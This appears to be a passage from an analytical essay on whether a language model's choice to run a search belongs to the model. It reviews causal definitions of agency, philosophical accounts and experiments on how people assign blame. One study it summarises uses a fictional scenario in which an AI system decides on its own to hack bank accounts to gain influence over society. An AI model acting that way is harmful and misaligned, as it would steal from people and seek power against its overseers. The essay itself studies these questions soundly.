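Being able to intervene in an agent's work is less useful when nobody has time to do it. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August interactive agents were working six hours for every hour that the company's employees worked. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. Many started building tools to monitor agents instead. Anthropic is an extreme case because it has organised its work around its own models, but an officer who starts ten research runs in a morning faces the same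 shortage of time.

### Whom people hold responsible

The answers to the four questions also affect whom people hold responsible when something goes wrong. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five experiments with British and American participants. Each participant read a story in which a user and an AI system contributed to the hacking of bank accounts, then rated from 0 to 100 how far each had caused the losses and how much blame each deserved.

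The second experiment compared three versions of the story. At low AI agency, the user told the system to make money by hacking banks. At medium agency, the user asked only for money and the system chose to hack. At high agency, the system chose both the goal and the means, after reasoning that money would give it more influence over society.

| AI agency | AI as cause | User as cause | Blame for AI | Blame for user |
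|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low: user sets goal and means | 62.2 | 82.0 | 47.4 | 86.7 |
| Medium: user sets goal, AI chooses means | 79.5 | 50.9 | 73.7 | 49.7 |
| High: AI sets goal and means | 78.1 | 48.0 | 73.2 | 49.4 |

Carro and Lagnado found that participants' causal ratings changed sharply when the system chose the means (medium agency). The ratings hardly changed further when it also chose the goal (high agency), and the difference between these two conditions was not significant.

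However, the comparison between low and medium agency is confounded because the user orders a crime in one story and makes an innocent request in the other. Some of the change must therefore reflect the user's intentions rather than the system's freedom to choose. The reported group sizes of 54, 56 and 52 also add up to three more people than the 159 recruited, though a discrepancy that small could hardly produce differences this large.

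In another experiment, an AI system told a person to hack banks and the person obeyed. Participants gave the person a causal rating of about 84, compared with the roughly 62 a system had received for obeying the same order from a human. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see a human as freer to refuse. Wooldridge similarly distinguishes agents, which can decline a request, from objects, which cannot.

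Adding the system's developer to the story lowered participants' ratings of the user but barely changed their ratings of the system. They considered the developer highly causal whether it had ignored its safety test results or never run the tests.

In the last experiment, Carro and Lagnado split the system into a language model, which planned the hack, and an "agentic tool", which carried it out. When the user had asked only for money, participants gave the tool a causal rating of 78.4, the language model 68.7 and the user 25.0. They assigned somewhat more causation to the part that acted than to the part that decided. This result is a poor guide to an ordinary harness because the story described the tool as retrieving passwords and transferring money "autonomously".

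All five experiments used fictional stories about one serious crime, and the participants had no stake in the outcome. In the medium version, as in Case C, a person sets the goal and the system chooses how to pursue it. The participants didn't judge a case like Ana's, but if the results carry over, people would hold an assistant more responsible for revealing her illness to a search engine when the assistant had chosen to search than when the officer had ordered that exact search.

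Carro and Lagnado use "agency" and "autonomy" almost interchangeably, because their stories vary only how far the system directs itself. The levels differ in who chooses the goal and the steps. Carro and Lagnado do not test whether running unattended or starting on a schedule changes how people judge a system.

### The legal definition

The European Union's AI Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as content, recommendations or decisions. The Act's introductory text describes autonomy as some degree of independence from human involvement. The Act does not require a system to generate its own goals or reach a particular level of autonomy.

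Letting a model choose to run a single search is therefore unlikely to change a system's legal status. The assistants in Cases A to E use a language model to produce answers, so they would almost certainly count as AI systems already, no matter who or what triggers the search. The nightly script probably would not, even though it runs by itself, because it only follows rules that people wrote. Whether the system in Case F counts depends on what the folder watcher contains.

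Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe the Act as a tiered system that matches safeguards to risk. Its stricter duties depend largely on what a system is for. An assistant that helps decide whom to promote would probably fall under the high-risk rules even if code triggered every search.

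## Whether the choice is the model's own

In Case C, the model writes the call that starts the search. But a company trained the model, and a developer described the search tool and may have added rules about when to use it, so one could say that the search only carries out their choices. The fourth premise is that the search does more than that. When people call a decision their own, they usually mean that they had a reason for it and would have decided differently without that reason. Researchers have turned this idea into a definition that can also apply to machines.

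### Acting because of the consequences

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) define an agent, roughly, as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way. One of their examples is a firm that sets its price to maximise profit. The firm is an agent because it would probably change the price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to fit a pipe exactly blocks the water, but it is not an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

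Kenton and colleagues express the definition with causal diagrams. In their smallest example, a mouse in the middle of three squares can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it intended with probability 0.75 and otherwise slides the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. The diagram has one node for the mouse's decision, one for its position and one for whether it gets the cheese. An arrow runs from the decision to the position, and another from the position to the cheese. If the mouse goes right, its chance of getting the cheese is

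$$0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.70$$

If it goes left, the chance is 0.30.

Kenton and colleagues add a second node behind each existing one for the mechanism that governs it. The mechanisms are the mouse's rule for choosing, the slipperiness of the ice and the usual location of the cheese. Suppose an experimenter moves the cheese so that it is on the right only 10% of the time, and lets the mouse learn this over many trials. Going left now gives the 0.70 chance, so the mouse changes its rule. The diagram shows this with an arrow from the cheese's usual location to the mouse's rule. Such an arrow is the sign of a decision. The rock has no such arrow, because changing the pipe does nothing to the rock.

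A further experiment can show what the mouse wants. If the experimenter gives it cheese wherever it ends up, a mouse that wants only cheese will stop adapting to the ice. A mouse that keeps adapting must value being on a particular square for its own sake.

### The blank-page test

The same method works for retrieval, at least as a thought experiment. The model decides whether to search, the search affects the text in its input, and that text affects whether its answer is right. A tester replaces the search tool with one that returns a blank page for every query, then counts the calls. Under the decision rule used earlier, a search is worth making only if it raises accuracy enough to justify making it, and blank pages cannot raise accuracy. A model that searches because of the results it expects should therefore stop once it has had a chance to learn that the pages are blank.

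The number of calls may rise before it falls, because a good searcher often rewords a query that finds nothing. Blank pages might also disrupt the model's behaviour in general, so the tester should restore the tool and check that the calls return. An even more informative test would blank only the policy archive and leave the personnel database working. Calls to the archive should then fall while calls to the database continue.

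Case B fails the test because its code searches for every question, whatever the results. In Case D, the model can reword its query after a blank page and, if the second page is also blank, stop searching within the same run and report that it could not find Ana's hire date.

In Case C, the blank page arrives after the model has made its only call. If each question starts with a fresh input, the model can't learn that the tool is broken and will keep searching. But if the officer asks several questions in one conversation and the harness keeps earlier results in the input, the model sees the first blank page before it decides whether to search for the second question. Whether a Case C system can pass therefore depends on how the developer handles conversations, whereas the loop in Case D guarantees that the model sees each result before its next decision.

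A very simple program could also pass. A programmer could add a counter to Case B that stops the search after three blank pages. But the counter would be useless if the tool began returning last year's policies, or if the price of a search rose tenfold. In *Agency from a causal perspective*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues suggest measuring how quickly and effectively a system adapts, and to how many different changes. The counter adapts quickly to one change, while a capable language model might adapt to many that nobody had listed.

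The definition also applies to Case C, even though the decision has only two options. Orseau and colleagues had earlier proposed that a system is an agent if a goal provides a compact description of its behaviour. Kenton and colleagues object that this doesn't work for a single yes-or-no decision, because a goal can't make the description of such a decision any shorter. Their own definition still applies because even a very simple policy can change when its consequences change.

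### Who gets credit for adapting

Calls to a tool can become less frequent after it breaks because the model responds to the failure, a company retrains the model, or a programmer rewrites the code. Under Kenton and colleagues' definition, a different system has adapted in each case.

| What changes | When | What the definition treats as the agent |
|---|---|---|
| The model reads a blank result, or a note that the archive is down, and stops searching | During a conversation | The model, with the harness that supplies the information |
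| A company retrains the model with the broken tool, and the new version rarely searches | Between versions of the model | The model together with its training process |
| A programmer deletes the search step from the code in Case B | When somebody notices the problem | The code together with the programmer |

Kenton and colleagues make the same distinction for thermostats, which Franklin, Graesser and Wooldridge had accepted as agents. If someone altered a heater so that it cooled the room, an existing thermostat would still switch it on when the room was cold, but the designers would have built the thermostat differently if they had known. The thermostat is therefore an agent only together with the process that created it. They reach the same conclusion about most systems trained by reinforcement learning, because their policy is frozen after training and would change only if someone retrained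 them.

A language model's parameters are also frozen while people use it, which suggests that it isn't an agent either. But it can respond when told in its input that the archive is down. Kenton and colleagues count humans as agents because humans usually adapt when they learn that their actions will have different consequences, and note that humans can easily be told this in words. A language model can be told in the same way. MacDermott and colleagues use the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between creatures that adapt by evolution, by experience, by planning and by learning from others. They place language models in the last group, partly because people can teach them in the prompt.

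The warning changes only the model's input and leaves the function from inputs to outputs the same, but this is a weak reason to deny that the choice is the model's own. A person who hears a warning and stays at home was also already disposed to respond to such warnings, and we still consider the decision theirs.

The result also depends on which variables the diagram includes. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that if a diagram leaves out a decision, their procedure may label one of that decision's effects as the decision instead. Suppose a diagram of Case B shows the search but omits the programmer. Over several months, the programmer rewrites the search step whenever the tool changes, so the search looks like a decision by the code. The same error could occur in Case C if a company retrains its model every few months. To find out what the model itself contributes, a tester has to keep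 the training and the code fixed.

### Functional agency

Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, build on this causal definition. They say a system has functional agency if it can use information from its environment to generate actions toward an objective, represent how actions relate to outcomes, and adapt when that relationship changes, so that it does at least as well as before. They treat each condition as a matter of degree.

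| System | Generating actions | Model of outcomes | Adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | From the current temperature only | None | None |
| Language model | From the conversation so far | Association | From context |
| Self-driving car | From the estimated state of the car and road | Intervention | From context |
| Human | From flexible knowledge and beliefs | Counterfactual | By reflecting on and revising how they learn |

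The terms in the third column come from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causality. In the leave example, association would mean that the model has learned that policy questions tend to go with archive searches. Intervention would mean representing what will happen if the model searches the archive now. A counterfactual concerns what would have happened if it had searched for Ana's surname instead.

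Miehling and colleagues' rating of "association" for language models is open to challenge, because models receive a description of what a search tool does, and a capable model can explain what would happen if every page came back blank. But a model might explain this correctly and keep searching anyway, so its calls would be better evidence than its explanation.

*Agency as a functional kind* (2026) is more demanding. It proposes that the essential property of an agent is the ability to make counterfactual models of the outcomes of its actions, and allows that artificial systems could have this ability. A language model falls short of it under Miehling and colleagues' ratings, although the two works may not use "counterfactual" in exactly the same sense.

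The ratings concern a language model without tools. Miehling and colleagues argue that interaction with an environment can raise the functional agency of the whole system. This favours Case D, where the model reads the result of each search before it acts again. They also say that functional agency is autonomy in how a system pursues its goals and does not require the system to set those goals itself. So the fact that the officer wrote the question is no reason to deny that the model chose how to answer it.

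### Beliefs, desires and useful predictions

Many philosophers think that an action requires more than adaptation. On the standard view, associated with the philosopher Donald Davidson, an action is something a person does intentionally, and it is caused by a desire and a belief that the act will help satisfy it. The officer acts if she opens a filing cabinet because she wants Ana's start date and believes it is inside, but not if she stumbles against the cabinet and a drawer slides open. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) note in *Transforming Agency* that even if events cause actions, as Davidson held, reasons, beliefs and desires are very special events. A critic can add that a language model has no beliefs or desires, so its output starts a search much as the stumble opens the drawer.

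Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, reply that a threshold based on beliefs and desires treats human agency as the standard for all agency and so excludes most animals. A functionalist, who defines mental states by what they do, could reply more directly that two of the model's states function as a belief and a desire if one registers missing information, the other favours correct answers, and together they produce the search.

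The functionalist reply makes the dispute partly a matter of evidence, and some of that evidence casts doubt on the premise. In the two small models that Cheng and colleagues probed, the signal that a tool was needed had little connection with the signal that a call was coming. The finding is stronger for arithmetic than for factual questions, and other models may differ. On Davidson's view, a search is an action only if the model's reason for searching causes it. This requirement applies to each search separately, so searching repeatedly in a loop does not help a model meet it.

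Dennett requires much less. On his view, the intentional stance, a system is an agent if people can usefully understand its behaviour as an attempt to achieve some objective. An observer who assumes that GPT-5 mini wants to answer correctly, and that it believes it lacks recent news, will predict searches on news questions and almost none on familiar facts, which is what Pathirage and Srijomkwan found. The same assumptions would have predicted Mistral Small's behaviour badly, since that model often reported insufficient information without searching. The stance may therefore justify calling one model an agent and not another, even if both have the same search tool.

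In Case B, the rule "it always searches" predicts everything, so assuming a desire adds nothing. In Case C, there is one decision and one search phrase to predict. In Case D, there is also how the model rewords failed queries, which follow-up searches it runs and when it stops, so assuming a desire is more useful there.

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, objects that such attributions are tools for prediction and do not show that beliefs mean anything to the system. A defender of Dennett can answer that people also rely on successful prediction when they attribute beliefs to one another. A more practical problem is that a prediction can succeed by accident. If every question in a test happened to need a search, the code in Case B would look as though it wanted the right answers. Changing the tool would reveal the difference. Kenton and colleagues suggest that their definition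 can be read as an elaboration of Dennett's.

### Agents that maintain themselves

Barandiaran and Almendros deny that language models are autonomous agents. On their account, an agent must meet three conditions. It produces or at least sustains itself, and so separates itself from its surroundings. Its own survival determines what is good or bad for it. It regulates its exchanges with its surroundings, which makes it the source of what it does.

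On one account of agency, a bacterium swimming towards sugar is acting. Its metabolism builds the membrane that separates it from the water. This makes sugar good for it and some other chemicals bad, and it moves accordingly. A hospital patient in a nurse's care benefits from what happens but is not acting, because the patient is not the source of it.

A language model fails the first two conditions. People and machines keep it running, its standards come from a training process that people designed, and it loses nothing if a search returns no results. Barandiaran and Almendros make a partial concession on the third condition. A model responds passively to a prompt, but its output then becomes part of its input, and agent-like extensions such as tools and memory strengthen this effect. With them, a model "can partially escape" its reactive nature. Case D is therefore closer to agency than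 Case C, since each query in the loop changes the input for the next decision, but neither qualifies because both still fail the first two conditions.

They also compare a language model to Leonard in the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and regains his agency by leaving himself notes and photographs. This comparison supports the case for the model's agency, perhaps more than they intended, because the harness plays roughly the same role in a tool loop as Leonard's notes by returning the record of earlier searches at every step. But Leonard writes his notes for his own purposes, while the model has only the officer's purposes.

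The best reply to Barandiaran and Almendros is that they define a particular kind of agency. They accept that language models can comfortably count as agents on another familiar theory, which explains the mind as inference from internal representations. Their argument is persuasive if a choice can belong to a system only when something is at stake for it. But an assistant that had to earn the money for its own electricity would have a stake in finding Ana's hire date, and it might still choose its search exactly as an assistant without that stake would. Having a stake bears on whether the assistant has interests, and only indirectly on whether the decision to search came from the model.

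### A history of one's own

Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil want a threshold for agency that doesn't require life or consciousness. They start from the idea that things can be "up to" an agent. It can be up to a cat whether it scratches the couch, but not whether it sheds hair. What is up to an agent always depends on its accessible history (what it has learned and done as an individual), its adaptive repertoire (the ways it can act, which experience can enlarge) and its environment. The agent's actions change all three. Agents also develop new goals while pursuing the ones they started with.

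Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil apply this test to Coscientist, a system that Boiko and colleagues built in 2023 from the language model GPT-4, a web search tool, a documentation reader, a program runner and laboratory equipment. When asked to carry out a Suzuki reaction, a standard procedure in chemistry, Coscientist wrote its own query about the best conditions and later performed the reaction in a real laboratory. It is a Case D system with unusually powerful tools, but they conclude that it is more like a tool than an agent because it always has the same four modules and starts afresh after each experiment.

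Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil are more willing to attribute agency to the characters that Park and colleagues placed in a simulated town, also in 2023. They think these characters could be called genuine agents within the simulation, although Park and colleagues made no such claim. Each character kept a record of its experiences, which shaped its later plans. When one character organised a Valentine's party, some of those invited changed their plans for the day and others declined.

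Owning a choice may not require a history that outlasts the task. A person who will remember nothing tomorrow can still decide where to look for her keys today. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil could reply that her earlier life still shapes the decision, while training gives a model only a character that every copy shares. This is a real difference between a person and a model, but it may not mean that the copy's decision belongs to someone else.

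Memory can also let a model adapt when it is limited to one search per question. Suppose the office assistant has this limit but saves a note on Monday that the policy archive returns blank pages. If it reads the note on Tuesday and skips the search, it adapts to the broken tool without a loop. It would still need an adaptive repertoire and new goals to meet the full threshold. Developers can add tools for memory or for writing new programs to both single-search and multi-search systems.

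### Sampling and choosing

Keshet's argument concerns moral responsibility. It has four premises:

1. Moral responsibility requires an agent that can make commitments.
2. Making commitments requires states that mean something to the agent itself, and the ability to regard its actions as its own.
3. An agent with these abilities has free will in the sense that matters for responsibility.
4. Language models lack these abilities.

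Keshet concludes that language models are not appropriate subjects of moral responsibility. To illustrate one of his premises, he compares a person who wrongly believes there is a dog in the yard with a thermometer that wrongly shows 22°C. The person is mistaken, but the thermometer is only malfunctioning, because its reading means something only to the people who use it.

Software picks each token using the probabilities the model assigns, often partly at random. If the token that opens a search call has a probability of 0.60, the assistant may search in about six runs out of ten and answer from memory in the rest. Keshet argues that this variation isn't choice, because randomness makes an output unpredictable without making anyone its author.

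He is right about randomness, but it does little to settle who made the choice. A developer can set the software to always pick the most probable token, and this makes the model no more or less the author of the search. The important point is how the model arrived at a 0.60 probability of searching for one question, and perhaps 0.99 for another whose answer it could not know. Random selection makes a large difference only when the probabilities are close.

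Keshet's account of training is also incomplete. He describes models that learn to predict the next token of human text, and says that sampling plays no part in training. In Search-R1, however, the model produced its own searches and answers during training, and the software strengthened the behaviour that led to correct answers, so the model learned from the outcomes of its searches as well as from human text.

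Keshet accepts that an action can be free even if something determined it, as long as the agent responds to reasons. He thinks language models fail this condition because statistical correlations govern their behaviour. But this describes how models produce their behaviour and leaves open whether they respond to reasons. If a model stops searching when searches become useless, and resumes when they work again, it is at least responding to what would be a person's reasons for doing the same. Keshet would answer that the model does not recognise these as reasons or endorse its response to them.

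That may be enough to deny moral responsibility, but the fourth premise requires much less than moral responsibility. A dog can choose which room to search for a ball, though nobody holds it morally responsible for the choice. Keshet treats Cases C and D alike because he regards even long chains of reasoning as further statistical selection.

Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, also deny that current systems have genuine agency, because they think these systems work within rigid boundaries of pre-programmed objectives. This argument, too, applies equally to Cases C and D. It is a stronger argument against the view that a model's goals are its own than against the view that its decision to search is, since an employee who works only on assigned tasks still decides which file to open.

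### Learning what a search is good for

In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin (2022) argues that reinforcement learning produces agents and supervised learning does not. In supervised learning, a system learns to give better outputs for individual inputs, usually from examples of correct outputs. Both methods produce systems that respond selectively to their inputs, which is enough to meet the philosopher Fred Dretske's criteria for agency. But in reinforcement learning, training also depends on what an output leads to, so this method can produce a system that uses the effects of its outputs on its later inputs to do well over a whole episode.

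Retrieval fits this description well, because a query is an output that changes the next input. Self-RAG's main model learned from labelled text where to write its retrieval token, so it copied judgements about when a search would help. Search-R1's models learned from whether their searches led to correct answers. Butlin's distinction therefore seems to separate two ways of learning the habit of searching. It doesn't distinguish Case C from Case D, because even one search changes the input the model uses to write its answer. A longer episode only gives reinforcement learning more of these effects to exploit. Most current models have had both kinds of training, so the distinction is harder to apply to a whole model than to one habit.

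Butlin disagrees with Kenton and colleagues about whether past adaptation is enough to make a model an agent. Suppose a model learned through reinforcement learning to search well, and keeps searching after its tool starts returning blank pages. By Butlin's criterion it would apparently still be an agent, because it searches as a result of the effects searches used to have. Kenton and colleagues would attribute the adaptation to the training process rather than to the model. The disagreement resembles one about a man who still walks to a shop that closed last year, since his habit is his own but no longer responds to what the walk achieves.

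In a later article, Butlin (2023) argues that some reinforcement learning systems, those that use a model of their environment to look ahead through possible actions, can do something that may reasonably be called acting for reasons. This is closer to Davidson's standard. It implies that a model that works out what a search is likely to find has a stronger claim to acting for reasons than one that searches from habit.

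*Understanding Artificial Agency* (Dung, 2025) replaces a single verdict on agency with a profile covering goal-directedness, autonomy, direct impact on the surrounding world, long-term planning and acting for reasons. Case D gives the model more opportunity than Case C to plan and to show that its actions respond to reasons. Its direct impact is no greater, because forty read-only searches don't change the personnel database. Dung's approach suits a case in which the choice of a search phrase can be the model's own even though the model has no say in the goal.

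### How much ownership the premise needs

| Position | Case C | Case D |
|---|---|---|
| Kenton and colleagues | Agent if the model adapts when news of the change reaches it | Agent if the model adapts to its results |
| Miehling and colleagues | Some functional agency | Probably more |
| Davidson's view | Depends on what causes the search | The same |
| Dennett's view | Agent if a goal helps to predict the search | The same, with more behaviour to predict |
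| Barandiaran and Almendros | Not an autonomous agent | Not an autonomous agent, but closer on one condition |
| Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil | Not an agent without a lasting history and an adaptive repertoire | The same |
| Keshet | Not morally responsible | Not morally responsible |
| Butlin | Depends on training | The same |
| Dung | A low profile | Higher on planning |

People who most firmly deny that a single optional search (Case C) makes a model an agent also deny that a tool loop (Case D) does. They object that the model doesn't maintain itself, has no lasting history or makes no commitments. Allowing more searches changes none of this, so they have little reason to treat the two cases differently. The views that favour Case D mostly concern how a system responds to consequences, and on those views the two cases differ in degree.

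Responsiveness to consequences seems the right standard for the fourth premise, because it distinguishes a search the model makes for its likely results from one it would make regardless of them. Self-maintenance and moral commitment matter for other questions, such as whether a system has interests or deserves blame. If responsiveness is the standard, the choice in Case C can be the model's own, but writing the call does not prove that it is.

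The developer's instructions complicate this but don't reverse it. If the developer writes in the system message, "Search the archive for every question about leave," a model that obeys even when the archive has returned ten blank pages behaves like the code in Case B, and the choice is mostly the developer's. If the developer writes only, "Search when it would help," the developer has supplied a goal and left the model to judge when a search would serve it. Whether the choice is the model's own can therefore depend on the instructions, even when the model, the tool and the limit of one search stay the same.
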